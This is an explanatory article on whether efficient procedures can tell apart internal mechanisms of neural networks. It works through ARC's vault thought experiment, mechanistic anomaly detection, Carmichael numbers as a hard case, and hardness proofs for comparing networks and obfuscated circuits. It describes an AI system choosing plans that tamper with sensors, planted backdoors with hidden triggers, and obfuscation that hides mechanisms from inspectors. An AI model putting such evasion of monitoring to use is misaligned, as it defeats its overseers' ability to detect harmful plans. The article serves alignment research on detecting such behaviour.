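# Can an efficient procedure tell apart different mechanisms that produce the same output in a neural network?

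## What it means to tell two mechanisms apart

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, which an automatic training process adjusts until the network gives the right outputs. Two networks, or one network on two inputs, can reach the same output by different internal processes, which researchers call mechanisms. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, do not yet know whether a procedure with limited computing time can tell mechanisms apart by examining the inside of a network. The question matters most when one mechanism is the intended one and the other only produces results that look the same.

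The parity of four bits makes a small example. Parity is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. One program computes it with a chain of XOR gates, where an XOR gate takes two bits and outputs 1 when they differ. Another program counts the ones and then checks whether the count is odd. The two agree on all 16 possible inputs. On the input 0110 they hold these values along the way:

| Bits read so far | XOR chain | Counter |
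|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 0 | 2 |
| 0110 | 0 | 2 |
| Output | 0 | 0, since 2 is even |

Inputs and outputs alone don't reveal which program is running, but the value after the third bit does, because only the counter ever holds a 2. A discriminator is a procedure that identifies which of two mechanisms produced an output. Here it needs to read only one number, whereas trained networks hold billions of unlabelled numbers.

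### The diamond and the cameras

Much of this research builds on a thought experiment from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) imagines a vault that holds a diamond and an AI system that runs the vault's locks and machinery. The core of the system is a predictor, a neural network that takes the current camera footage and a candidate plan and predicts what the cameras will show if the system carries out the plan. The system goes through many plans, a model trained on human judgments rates the predicted footage for each one, and the system picks a plan with a high rating. Many plans are too complicated for a person to follow, so the people who provide judgments for the rating model can base them only on the footage.

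Under one plan, the doors lock, the thief gives up, and the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is still there. Under another, the thief takes the diamond and the cameras show a planted picture of it. A good predictor correctly predicts footage of a diamond in both cases.

If the predicted videos match pixel for pixel, no test on the footage can separate these plans, because it gets the same input for both and must give the same verdict. This holds whether a security guard or another neural network does the testing. Real forgeries would seldom match that closely, but the system searches for plans that rate well, so it will tend to find forgeries whose flaws the raters miss. Extra cameras make tampering harder, but the same argument applies to the larger set of images. Christiano and colleagues favoured having many sensors but did not want to depend on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated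 plan might defeat them all, and because a vault that needs ever more cameras to guard against its own control system is already in a dangerous state.

The predictor's internal values might reveal tampering, because the network presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere in them to predict correctly what a tampered camera will show. Christiano and colleagues worked this through for a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, a web of variables linked by probabilities. In that case, the tampering must show up in the probabilities of some of the variables. For an arbitrary trained network, the claim that tampering is represented internally is a plausible guess.

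One could try to read those values by training an extra output, a "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in place, using easy cases where people can supply the right answers. But at least two reporters fit those answers perfectly. One translates the predictor's internal values into an answer. The other works out what a person would believe after watching the footage and outputs that. They agree wherever the person would be right, which covers the whole training set if the labels contain no mistakes, and they disagree when tampering succeeds. So the original problem recurs in the reporter, where two different mechanisms can give the same answers throughout training.

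A later proposal, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, does not use the questions and answers. It starts with footage in which the diamond really did stay in place and looks for the reason the predictor outputs a steady diamond. Roughly, the reason is that light keeps bouncing off an arrangement of atoms that does not change. For each new plan, the method then checks whether that reason still explains the prediction. If a thief swaps in a fake between two frames, the picture stays steady, but now because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. The normal explanation would fail even for an atom-for-atom replica. It relies on small disturbances being unable to shift a diamond's atoms, but here a very large disturbance happened to end in the same arrangement.

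This is called mechanistic anomaly detection. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing inside the network. A network may process an unusual input normally and an innocuous one abnormally. Mark Xu, one of the researchers behind the idea, told AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, that the aim is some guarantee that a system uses the same kinds of mechanisms in new situations as in training. He worried about a system that keeps checking whether it could get away with murder, and behaves well throughout training because the answer there is always no.

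Language models provide many milder cases, and ARC listed several as research problems. For example, when a model writes a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong, either the model lacks the answer or it has the answer and is writing a character who doesn't. Similarly, when a model says yes to the question of whether at least one of two statements is true, it may do so because it treats the first as true or because it treats the second as true.

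### Three different questions

"Can we tell the mechanisms apart?" may mean any of three things, and the answers need not agree.

The attribution question is which mechanism produced a network's output on a particular input. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, provides an example small enough to describe completely. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves diagonally, one cell every four steps. ARC imagined one sensor at position (25, 25) and another at (75, 75). In every training example where the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider triggered both. In a new example, two unrelated gliders might hit the sensors with the same timing. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes the tool researchers would want, a detector that distinguishes sensor patterns caused by a single glider from coincidences.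 Someone watching the grid could follow the glider, but the task is harder for someone who can see only the inside of a network trained to predict the sensors.

The construction question is whether anyone can produce such a discriminator, given the network. A discriminator can exist even if nobody can find it, just as a short set of instructions for opening a locked safe exists even when the owner has forgotten the combination.

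Joe Benton distinguished attribution from construction in a comment on ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, a post by ARC founder Paul Christiano. In his definitions, attribution requires only that an efficient algorithm exist that takes an input and outputs the mechanism the model uses on it. Construction requires an efficient algorithm that takes the model and outputs a program that can do this attribution for any input in reasonable time. Solving construction therefore also solves attribution, but not the reverse.

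In practice, a company needs a method for constructing discriminators. When it has just trained a predictor, nobody has catalogued the network's mechanisms, and a proof that a good discriminator exists would not stop any bad plans. The method also has to carry over to other networks, because the company will soon train another. Attribution still matters, because no method can construct an efficient discriminator where none exists. Christiano made this point about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks. However well researchers understand a network in some other sense, they cannot tell tampering from success if no efficient algorithm can.

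In reply to Benton, Christiano granted that construction in its literal form is not plausible, because someone could scramble a program so that nobody can work out what it does. He wanted a weaker version, in which the discriminator can use extra information about the network, a sort of key, provided that the key is no harder to learn than the network was. The reasoning is that finding the way to unscramble a program is as easy as finding the scrambled program, so a training process that can find the scrambled program can also find the key. This argument is about how training searches, and it would need separate support.

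The comparison question is whether a procedure, given two networks with the same behaviour and no particular input, can tell which is which. For the XOR chain and the counter, it plainly can. But a programmer could rewrite both so thoroughly that no recognisable count remains. The extreme form of such rewriting, indistinguishability obfuscation, makes any two programs of the same size and behaviour look alike to every efficient procedure.

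A negative answer about comparison supports only a limited negative answer about attribution. A proof that no one can tell two networks apart rules out a discriminator that works on every network, because anybody could run it on both and compare the verdicts. This assumes that the rewriting left each mechanism in place, which is debatable. The proof does not rule out a discriminator made for one network, perhaps with a key inside it, because that discriminator need not work on any other network.

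### Computing time and access

In the theory of computation, a procedure is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows at most as a fixed power of the size of the problem, such as n² or n³. Computing the parity of n bits takes n − 1 XOR gates. Listing all the outputs takes 2ⁿ rows, which is 16 for four bits and about 10³⁰ for a hundred, so nobody can compare two large networks by trying every input. The definition concerns growth, so it applies to families of networks of increasing size and not to one fixed network, for which even an enormous lookup table would count as efficient.

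The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a yes has a short proof that a polynomial-time procedure can check. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates the idea with Sudoku, where solving a puzzle can be painstaking but checking a finished grid takes seconds. "Is there an input on which these two networks disagree?" is an NP question, because anyone who has such an input can run both networks on it and compare the outputs. The class coNP contains the questions for which a no has a short proof of this kind. "Do these two networks agree on every input?" is a coNP question, because one input on which they disagree proves that the answer is no, though a yes may have no short proof.

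Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some NP questions have no polynomial-time procedure. As Basu and Sabin reported, the matter was still open in late November 2026, though the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had just written that a proof felt close. Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November, and Aaronson (2026) described the releases the next day in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Until someone proves P ≠ NP, many claims that a task has no efficient procedure must rely on an unproven assumption of this sort.

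The assumption is often that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. For example, multiplying two large primes is quick, but no publicly known method for an ordinary computer recovers them from the product in polynomial time. Suppose a network applies such a function to its input and switches to a hidden mechanism if the result matches a stored value. A person can read the function and the stored value from the network's parameters and still have no feasible way to find a trigger, which is an input that causes the switch.

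If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, but a proof of P ≠ NP would not by itself show that they exist. A function believed to be one-way may also turn out not to be. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries to the US government that affect the security of some cryptographic systems in use, though security agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Days earlier, Anthropic had published theoretical results that lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, a family of mathematical problems on which some newer encryption relies. An impossibility proof that assumes only that some one-way function exists still applies if one candidate fails, but a proof that assumes a particular lattice problem is hard no longer supports its conclusion if that problem turns out to be easy.

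Two kinds of object are computationally indistinguishable when no efficient (polynomial-time) procedure, given an object of a randomly chosen kind, can correctly identify its kind noticeably more than half the time. For example, a program might stretch 100 random bits into 1,000. Its outputs make up at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so a procedure with unlimited computing time could almost always distinguish them from 1,000 coin flips. If one-way functions exist, some programs of this type have outputs that no efficient procedure can distinguish from coin flips. Two mechanisms might likewise be very different even though no efficient procedure can distinguish them.

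A procedure's access to the network matters as much as its time limit. With black-box access, it can examine only inputs and outputs, which for the parity programs are the 16 matching rows. White-box access adds every parameter and internal value, including the 2 that identifies the counter.

It also matters whether the procedure is given a suspicious input. Run-time detection means deciding whether the output on a particular input came from the usual mechanism. Static detection means deciding, from the network alone, whether it contains a hidden mechanism. ARC drew this contrast for backdoors, hidden mechanisms that an attacker plants in a network during training, and expected run-time detection to be "radically easier". In the network with the stored value, for example, an inspector who has the trigger can run the network and watch the switch happen. An inspector without the trigger has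 to recognise the switch among the parameters, where an attacker has a strong incentive to disguise it. Run-time detection is the attribution question applied to a hidden mechanism, while static detection is closer to comparing a clean network with a backdoored one.

### The missing definition of a mechanism

Researchers have no agreed definition of when two mechanisms count as distinct, and even the parity example is ambiguous. On the input 0110, the counter's running totals in binary are 0, 1, 10 and 10. Their last digits are 0, 1, 0 and 0, which are exactly the values the XOR chain holds. So one could fairly describe the counter as an XOR chain that also stores an extra digit, and conclude that the two programs share a mechanism.

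One could also draw finer distinctions and split the XOR chain itself. A circuit could XOR the first two bits, XOR the last two, and then XOR the results. On 0110, its three gates output 1, 1 and 0, while the gates of the original chain output 1, 0 and 0. If any difference in intermediate values makes a new mechanism, this circuit is one, though there seems to be little reason to detect it.

ARC uses explanations to tell mechanisms apart. An output has a different mechanism behind it if the explanation that covers the trusted cases fails to cover this one. That fits the vault well, but it depends on what counts as an explanation, and ARC acknowledged that it did not yet have an adequate notion of one. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* lists making the notion precise as one of three major challenges, along with finding explanations for the behaviours that matter and checking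 whether a given instance of a behaviour happens because of a given explanation.

Christiano's working conjecture in ARC's post was that an efficient procedure can always distinguish sufficiently distinct mechanisms. Nobody has stated this precisely, which makes counterexamples hard to judge. He gave about a 20% chance that some version is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. He asked for a function with two clearly distinct mechanisms, either of which can make the output 1, and no known efficient way to tell which one did so on a given input. He had no example, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, since few people can search for a counterexample to an imprecise statement.

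Without a definition of "distinct", a defender of the conjecture could dismiss any counterexample by saying that its two mechanisms were never distinct in the relevant sense. Christiano called this danger gerrymandering. In the extreme case, "distinct" would mean "distinct in a way that some efficient procedure can detect", which would make the conjecture true by definition and useless to anyone guarding a diamond. A very fine-grained definition has the opposite fault, because a pair of deliberately scrambled programs might refute the conjecture without showing anything about tampering. A useful definition would have to ignore differences like the order of the XOR gates without mentioning detectability.

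In the meantime, researchers can work on cases where nobody disputes that the mechanisms differ. One is a planted backdoor, since whoever planted it knows which outputs it caused. In another, from number theory, a number passes a primality test either because it is prime or because of a coincidence among its factors.

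## An example from number theory: prime numbers and numbers that pass as prime

A prime is a whole number above 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself, and a composite number is one with additional divisors. Trying every possible divisor takes too long for a number with hundreds of digits, so practical tests check for another property that all primes share. The oldest such test occasionally passes a composite number. Christiano made this test his main hard case in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022), because a number can pass for two very different reasons that produce the same test result.

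### The Fermat test

In 1640 Pierre de Fermat stated that if n is prime, then for every whole number a, aⁿ and a leave the same remainder on division by n. For example, if n is 7 and a is 3, then 3⁷ is 2,187, which is 312 × 7 + 3, so the remainder is 3. To test a number n, one picks a random a below n, called the base, and checks whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a. With base 2, 9 fails because 2⁹ is 512, which leaves the remainder 8 instead of 2. The test is efficient because one can compute the remainder of aⁿ by repeated squaring, keeping only the remainder at each step. A 300-digit number takes about 1,000 squarings.

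The case n = 5 shows why primes pass. Expanding (a + 1)⁵ gives a⁵ + 5a⁴ + 10a³ + 10a² + 5a + 1. The four middle coefficients are divisible by 5, so (a + 1)⁵ leaves the same remainder as a⁵ + 1 when divided by 5. Setting a = 1 shows that 2⁵ leaves the same remainder as 2, setting a = 2 then shows that 3⁵ leaves the same remainder as 3, and so on. The argument works for every prime p because p divides the middle coefficients of (a + 1)ᵖ.

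Most composite numbers fail the test. Below 1,000, all 168 primes pass with base 2, and so do three composite numbers, 341, 561 and 645. A composite number that passes is called a pseudoprime to that base. The textbook section *Primes* states that if n is a pseudoprime to base 2, so is 2ⁿ − 1, which means there are infinitely many. Pseudoprimes usually fail when the base is changed. For example, 341 and 645 fail with base 3, but 561 passes with every base.

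Numbers like 561 are called Carmichael numbers, after Robert Carmichael, who described them in 1910. A composite number n passes for every base exactly when n has no repeated prime factor and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime p that divides n. The number 561 meets both conditions because it equals 3 × 11 × 17, and 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16.

We can see why this works by taking one prime factor at a time. By Fermat's theorem, a¹⁶ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 17, unless 17 divides a. Since 560 is 35 × 16, a⁵⁶⁰ also leaves remainder 1, so a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. If 17 does divide a, both leave remainder 0. The same reasoning applies to 3 and 11, so all three primes divide a⁵⁶¹ − a, and therefore their product does too. This last step fails when a prime factor repeats. ARC's version of the condition doesn't mention repeated factors, but they matter: 9 = 3 × 3 meets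 that condition, because 3 − 1 = 2 divides 9 − 1 = 8, yet 9 fails the test.

So a number can pass the test for two reasons. A prime meets the condition trivially, because its only prime factor is n itself and n − 1 divides n − 1. A Carmichael number meets it through a coincidence among its several prime factors. Christiano suggested thinking of the test as an attempt to detect factors that fails on Carmichael numbers because all the signs of a factor happen to cancel.

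### Two tests that catch the impostors

Gary Miller published a better test in 1976, and Michael Rabin published a randomised version of it in 1980. The Miller–Rabin test uses square roots of 1, meaning numbers whose square leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. Two of them are always 1 and n − 1, which behaves like −1. If n is prime, there are no others, because n divides x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1) for any such root x, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. If n is composite, some of its prime factors can divide x − 1 and the rest x + 1, so 1 can have other square roots.

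To apply the test to 561 with base 2, one takes as many factors of 2 as possible out of 560, which gives 16 × 35. One then computes 2³⁵ and squares it four times:

| Power of 2 | Remainder on division by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2³⁵ | 263 |
| 2⁷⁰ | 166 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 |

The last row shows why 561 passes the Fermat test. But the square of 67 is 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. If 561 were prime, the only such roots would be 1 and 560. The root 67 also gives a factorization, because 66 shares the divisor 33 with 561, 68 shares the divisor 17, and 33 × 17 is 561. When the test also checks for such roots, at least three quarters of the possible bases show that an odd composite number is composite, so its chance of passing with 20 random bases is below one in a trillion.

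Miller's original version used no randomness and tried every base up to a modest limit. The proof that this was enough assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where certain functions equal zero. Levent Alpöge announced a proof of that hypothesis on 20 November 2026, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, described four machine checks of the proof, all of which finished without errors. Miller's test therefore no longer depends on an unproved assumption, but people do not yet understand the proof well. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, described it as an enormous proof written only in the formal language of the proof checker Lean, and expected it to take some time to digest.

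Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found the AKS test in 2002. It was the first efficient test to need neither randomness nor an unproved assumption. It uses the same expansion that explains why primes pass the Fermat test, but keeps a symbol X where the Fermat test has a number. If n is prime, (X + a)ⁿ equals Xⁿ + a once multiples of n are dropped, because n divides all the middle coefficients. This fails for 561, since the coefficient of X³ in (X + 1)⁵⁶¹ is 29,269,240, which leaves a remainder of 187 when divided by 561. Replacing X with any whole number makes the leftover terms add up to a multiple of 561, so the Fermat test doesn't detect that 561 is composite.

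Writing out the expansion would take too long for a large n. The AKS test therefore treats Xʳ as 1 for some small number r, which reduces the expansion to r totals that repeated squaring can compute quickly. Christiano described a randomised form in which, if n is composite, at least one total is very likely to be wrong.

Some programs produce evidence that 561 is not prime while running the Fermat test. One standard way to compute 2⁵⁶¹ builds up the exponent as 1, 2, 4, 8, 17, 35, 70, 140, 280, 561, and its intermediate remainders include 263, 166, 67 and 1. Anyone with white-box access could read off the 67, much as an inspector could identify the counter by its 2 in the parity example. Another standard way multiplies together 2¹, 2¹⁶, 2³² and 2⁵¹², and 67 never comes up. Two programs for the same weak test can therefore differ in how easily an inspector can separate its two causes of "pass".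 With the first program, the inspector still has to know that a 67 followed by a 1 is evidence that 561 is not prime.

### Searching with a weak test

Carmichael numbers are so rare that they hardly affect the Fermat test when it is run on random numbers. There are 78,498 primes below a million and 43 Carmichael numbers. Someone who knew only the test, and had seen random numbers pass it, could reasonably come up with the idea of a prime to explain the results and treat the test as its definition.

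Christiano was concerned about what happens when such a person searches for a prime with some additional property. Suppose the person wants a prime between 550 and 570 that ends in 1. The only candidates are 551 and 561. The first is 19 × 29 and fails the test with base 2, but 561 passes however often the person repeats the test. The search therefore returns 561, even though no prime has that property. More generally, the search is likely to return an impostor when the property is rare among primes but common among composite numbers.

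In the vault example, the test corresponds to the predictor, and a pass corresponds to footage of a diamond. Plans that keep the diamond safe correspond to primes, and plans that fake the footage correspond to Carmichael numbers. When plans are chosen at random, a diamond on camera may nearly always mean that the diamond is in the vault. This can stop being true when plans are found by searching for ones that are feasible and rate well, particularly if faking the footage is easier than stopping the thief.

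Such a predictor would contain no usable record of whether the diamond was still there, just as the Fermat test does not compute the factors of n. No system of rewards could make it report tampering. Christiano acknowledged that one could argue that this is not an alignment failure because the system does not know what it is doing. He advised against that argument while nobody has a clear definition of knowledge, because the system would still choose effective and harmful plans.

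A commenter on the post argued that the Fermat case is a failure of capability, not alignment. The commenter imagined tampering by some undiscovered physical effect that never shows up in the training data. No AI could learn to recognise it, and the usual remedy would be to catch an instance and train on it. An AI also could not deliberately tamper by a method it knew nothing about. If it tampered by accident while trying random actions, other side effects would probably reveal the tampering.

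Christiano replied that an undiscovered effect did not worry him, because a predictor with no information about the effect cannot predict that a plan using it will succeed, so the search would select that plan only by chance. Carmichael numbers are different because the same calculation that shows a prime will pass the Fermat test also shows that they will, so anyone who tries random numbers until one passes can find them. In the dangerous case, the predictor has learned enough about the world to predict good footage but cannot distinguish the two ways of getting it.

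This answers the part of the objection that concerns the search, since better prediction of the footage would not remove the problem and might help the search find more forgeries. The commenter's remedy could still work if people catch and label a few impostors and train a discriminator on them, provided that a suitable discriminator exists and training can find it. But in the vault, nobody can be sure of catching the first successful forgery.

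The commenter accepted the logic but doubted that any realistic predictor would work this way. Christiano had compared the predictor to a scrambled simulation of physics, but the commenter thought that even this would not hide the difference, because a simulation goes through events in order, so the theft would appear somewhere in it. The predictor would have to be a tangle of shortcuts that predicts the right footage without representing those events. Christiano agreed that such a model sounded bizarre and thought that researchers should be able to rule it out one way or another. Whether training produces such predictors is an empirical question that number theory cannot settle.

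### From the weak test to the strong ones

For primes, the attribution question has an answer, because Miller–Rabin can identify which kind of number produced a pass. The construction question is still unanswered, because nobody knows a general method for turning the Fermat test into Miller–Rabin or AKS without drawing on number theory. The three tests have much in common, but ARC saw no obvious automatic way to get from the Fermat test to either of the stronger ones. Both stronger tests are also more complicated, so a training process that finds the Fermat test might have much more trouble finding them.

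In the comments, Christiano described success as a program that takes a model, an explanation of its mechanism and a short piece of advice, and outputs a discriminator. The advice plays the role of the key in his reply to Benton, and it would have to be shorter than the model and the explanation together. Given the Fermat test and suitable advice, the program would have to output a correct primality test. The advice might, for instance, specify parts of the calculation to randomise.

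That kind of advice does work in another case. The determinant of a two-by-two table with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc. It can be zero because each product contains a zero, as with rows (1, 2) and (0, 0), or because two nonzero products cancel, as with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). To tell these causes apart, we can replace every nonzero entry with a fresh random number and compute the determinant again. It will still be zero for the first table, but almost certainly not for the second. The method also works efficiently on large tables, without listing the products.

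The Fermat test already picks its base at random, but this does not help with the composite numbers called Carmichael numbers. AKS instead replaces a number in the test with a symbol. Christiano thought it plausible that short advice could specify this change, though he had not found a way to write it. Even if such advice exists, it can be hard to find. Gradient descent, the usual training method, improves a network by many small adjustments, and it might reach the Fermat test easily but never reach the advice.

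He was doubtful mainly because a program of the kind he wanted would have to produce, without using any facts about numbers, a discovery that mathematicians made only in the 1970s. By then they had known about Carmichael numbers for more than sixty years. He concentrated on primes because the prospects looked worst there, and said that success would make him meaningfully more optimistic about the whole conjecture.

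Finding a fast test was probably easier than the delay suggests. For much of that time, people had no electronic computers to run one on and little practical need for large primes. The proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis also suggests that the time people took to find Miller's test is a poor guide to how long an AI system would need. But an AI system that found Miller's test by studying numbers would have to make a separate discovery about vaults to find a discriminator for a vault predictor, and perhaps another for the next network, so it would not be the program Christiano wanted.

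### How much the example supports

Christiano conjectured that an efficient procedure can always distinguish sufficiently distinct mechanisms. He would have had a convincing counterexample if there were no efficient method for separating primes from Carmichael numbers. An efficient method exists, so he counted the case as modest evidence for the conjecture, and he knew of no other case that came closer to refuting it.

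It also weakens one of the conjecture's main attractions, the intuition that a hidden fact affecting a program's output should be detectable somewhere inside the program. A number's factors determine whether it passes the Fermat test, although the test never computes them. Similarly, a nonzero determinant guarantees that one can pick a nonzero entry from every row without using any column twice, but it does not identify which entries to pick. Hidden facts can therefore affect an output while remaining implicit, even if some other efficient procedure can detect them in every case Christiano knew.

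Christiano gave a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. His estimate took into account that the claim would apply to every program, and so would have consequences for number theory and the study of physical systems as well as for neural networks. He had seen nothing like it and thought any claim of that kind was probably false. He also doubted that finding a discriminator would be feasible even where one exists, citing primes as evidence.

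One reader proposed as a counterexample a function that scrambles its input with a secret formula to get two numbers, y and z, and outputs 1 if y × z equals y. This happens when z is 1 or when y is 0, and nobody could tell which from the inputs and outputs. But the conjecture allows the discriminator to examine the calculation, where it can read y and z.

No full counterexample seems to have appeared since 2022, but there also seems to be no precise statement to refute. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher later wrote that nobody had turned the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Many of his colleagues were still optimistic, but the work was mostly "on the back burner" while they studied why models perform well.

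Primes and Carmichael numbers may not pass the test by distinct mechanisms, since one explanation covers both: n has no repeated prime factor, and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p. ARC's approach would flag 561 as an anomaly if the explanation for the trusted cases is "n is prime", but not if it is the more general condition. One of Christiano's aims was to find a precise sense in which the two mechanisms are not really distinct but tampering is still a distinct mechanism. The example would then no longer count against the conjecture.

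The example also only loosely resembles tampering. Christiano called it "a single lame example" and said it felt extremely unlike tampering with sensors. No sequence of events makes a number prime, whereas a forged video exists because a thief replaced the real picture with a planted one. A predictor that models those events gives a discriminator much more information than the Fermat test does.

The example is better evidence about construction than about attribution. People had a useful test in the Fermat test, knew that some composite numbers passed it, and went decades without an efficient way to detect them, even though nobody had designed the test to conceal anything. A company with a newly trained predictor could be in the same position even if Christiano's conjecture is true.

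## Proofs that no efficient procedure works for every network

A network's builder may hide a mechanism on purpose, so inspectors want a procedure that works on every network. Several proofs show that no efficient procedure can do this, but nearly all of them depend on unproved assumptions about computation, some of which are more likely to be true than others.

### Whether a hidden branch ever runs

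The simplest proof uses satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any choice of bits makes a logical formula true. For example, "(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁)" is satisfiable because setting x₁ to 0 and x₂ to 1 makes it true. Given any formula, a programmer can write a program that works normally unless its input makes the formula true, when it runs a hidden branch instead. Deciding whether that branch can ever run is the same as deciding whether the formula is satisfiable.

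Satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that an efficient procedure for it would give one for every other problem in NP. This makes it hard to compare Boolean circuits, which are fixed arrangements of logic gates that compute functions of bits. If one circuit computes a formula and another always outputs 0, they agree on every input exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Deciding whether two circuits agree on every input is therefore coNP-complete, meaning that it is one of the hardest problems in coNP. If P ≠ NP, no efficient procedure can do it for all circuits.

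Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which take a weighted sum of their inputs, add a constant, and output the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. These networks accept fractions as well as bits, so the result for Boolean circuits does not automatically carry over. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) proved that comparing two ReLU networks is also coNP-complete if they have two or more hidden layers (layers of units between input and output).

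Their proof turns a formula into a network. Each clause, a group of conditions joined by "or", gets a unit that outputs 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails. In the example, the unit for "x₁ or x₂" computes max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), and the unit for "not x₁" computes max(0, x₁). A final unit subtracts both values from ⅓ and outputs the result if it is positive:

| x₁, x₂ | Unit for "x₁ or x₂" | Unit for "not x₁" | Output |
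|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | ⅓ |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This construction can fail when inputs are fractions. The four clauses "x₁ or x₂", "x₁ or not x₂", "not x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or not x₂" cannot all hold, but when both inputs are ½, all four units output 0 and the network outputs ⅓. Stargalla and colleagues fixed this by also subtracting each input's distance from the nearer of 0 and 1. When both inputs are ½, these distances add up to 1, so the output drops to 0. For n variables, they replaced ⅓ with 1/(n + 1) and proved that the output is then positive for some input if and only if the formula is satisfiable. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the network computes the same function as one that always outputs 0. A formula with 100 variables and 500 clauses needs only 901 units, and all the weights are 0, ±1 or ±2.

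Networks with one hidden layer are easier to compare. Each hidden unit puts a straight crease in the function, and a procedure can subtract one network from the other and check whether the creases cancel. If they do, the difference is an affine function, and checking it at n + 1 suitable points, where n is the number of inputs, settles whether it is zero everywhere. But small changes to the problem make it hard again. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) proves that if the output of a one-hidden-layer network is thresholded to 0 or 1, deciding whether the network always outputs 0 is NP-hard, even with three hidden units. The three units can test whether a list of numbers splits into two groups with equal sums, which is hard when the numbers have many digits.

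The problem is also hard when small differences in output are tolerated. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding whether two ReLU networks ever differ by more than a set amount is NP-complete. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) repaired a gap in the argument that this problem is in NP.

All these proofs use carefully chosen weights, so the hardness might come from exact coincidences among them. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) considers networks without such coincidences and argues that the comparison probably stays coNP-hard, since a tiny adjustment to any network's weights removes the coincidences. This argument is evidence but not yet a proof, and even a proof would not settle whether trained networks are hard to compare.

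These results limit static detection but not run-time detection, since anyone who has the suspicious input can evaluate the formula on it. They also have little bearing on mechanisms that always give the same output. Someone who knows that the XOR chain and the counter agree on every input still has to work out which one a given network uses.

### Programs that agree everywhere

An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient randomized procedure that rewrites a Boolean circuit without changing the function it computes. If two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, their rewritten versions must be computationally indistinguishable.

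Boaz Barak and six colleagues introduced this definition in 2001, in a paper whose main result was that a stronger kind of obfuscation is impossible. Under the stronger kind, anything one could efficiently compute with white-box access to the rewritten program, one could also compute from its inputs and outputs alone. Their counterexample is, roughly, a program that outputs a stored secret when its input is the code of any program that behaves the same way. Anyone who has the program, however scrambled, can get the secret by running it on its own code, which someone with only black-box access doesn't have. So for some functions, no scrambling can prevent people from learning more from a program's code than from its inputs and outputs.

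Indistinguishability obfuscation escapes this counterexample because it guarantees only that two programs with the same behaviour will look alike once obfuscated, not that their secrets stay hidden. For years, nobody could build such an obfuscator on assumptions that cryptographers trusted, until Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai did so in a paper published in 2021. The result is still theoretical, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) described such obfuscators as far from practical.

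If efficient obfuscators exist, the answer to the comparison question is no, and this follows almost directly from the definition of an obfuscator. An XOR chain and a counter can both compute the parity of n bits, and adding idle gates to the smaller one makes their sizes equal. If an efficient discriminator could identify whether any given circuit came from an XOR chain or a counter noticeably more often than by guessing, it could distinguish the obfuscated versions of these two circuits, which the definition rules out. The same argument works for any two circuits with the same size and behaviour, even if the discriminator is given both originals.

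### Hiding a mechanism or replacing it

The proof shows that nobody can tell which program the obfuscator started from, but not that two different mechanisms survived the rewriting. The definition of indistinguishability permits an obfuscator that goes through all circuits of the same size in alphabetical order and outputs the first one that computes the same function. This obfuscator would turn the XOR chain and the counter into the same circuit, with a single mechanism, so a discriminator that gave both the same verdict would be right.

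If P ≠ NP, that obfuscator cannot be efficient, and neither can any other procedure that always turns circuits that agree into the same circuit. An efficient one would let anyone quickly check whether two circuits agree by rewriting both and comparing the results, and checking this is coNP-complete. A subtler argument covers obfuscators that make random choices, but it needs a somewhat stronger conjecture. So under these conjectures, for at least some pairs of programs, an efficient obfuscator's output must contain information about which program it started from, and an inspector with unlimited computing time could find it.

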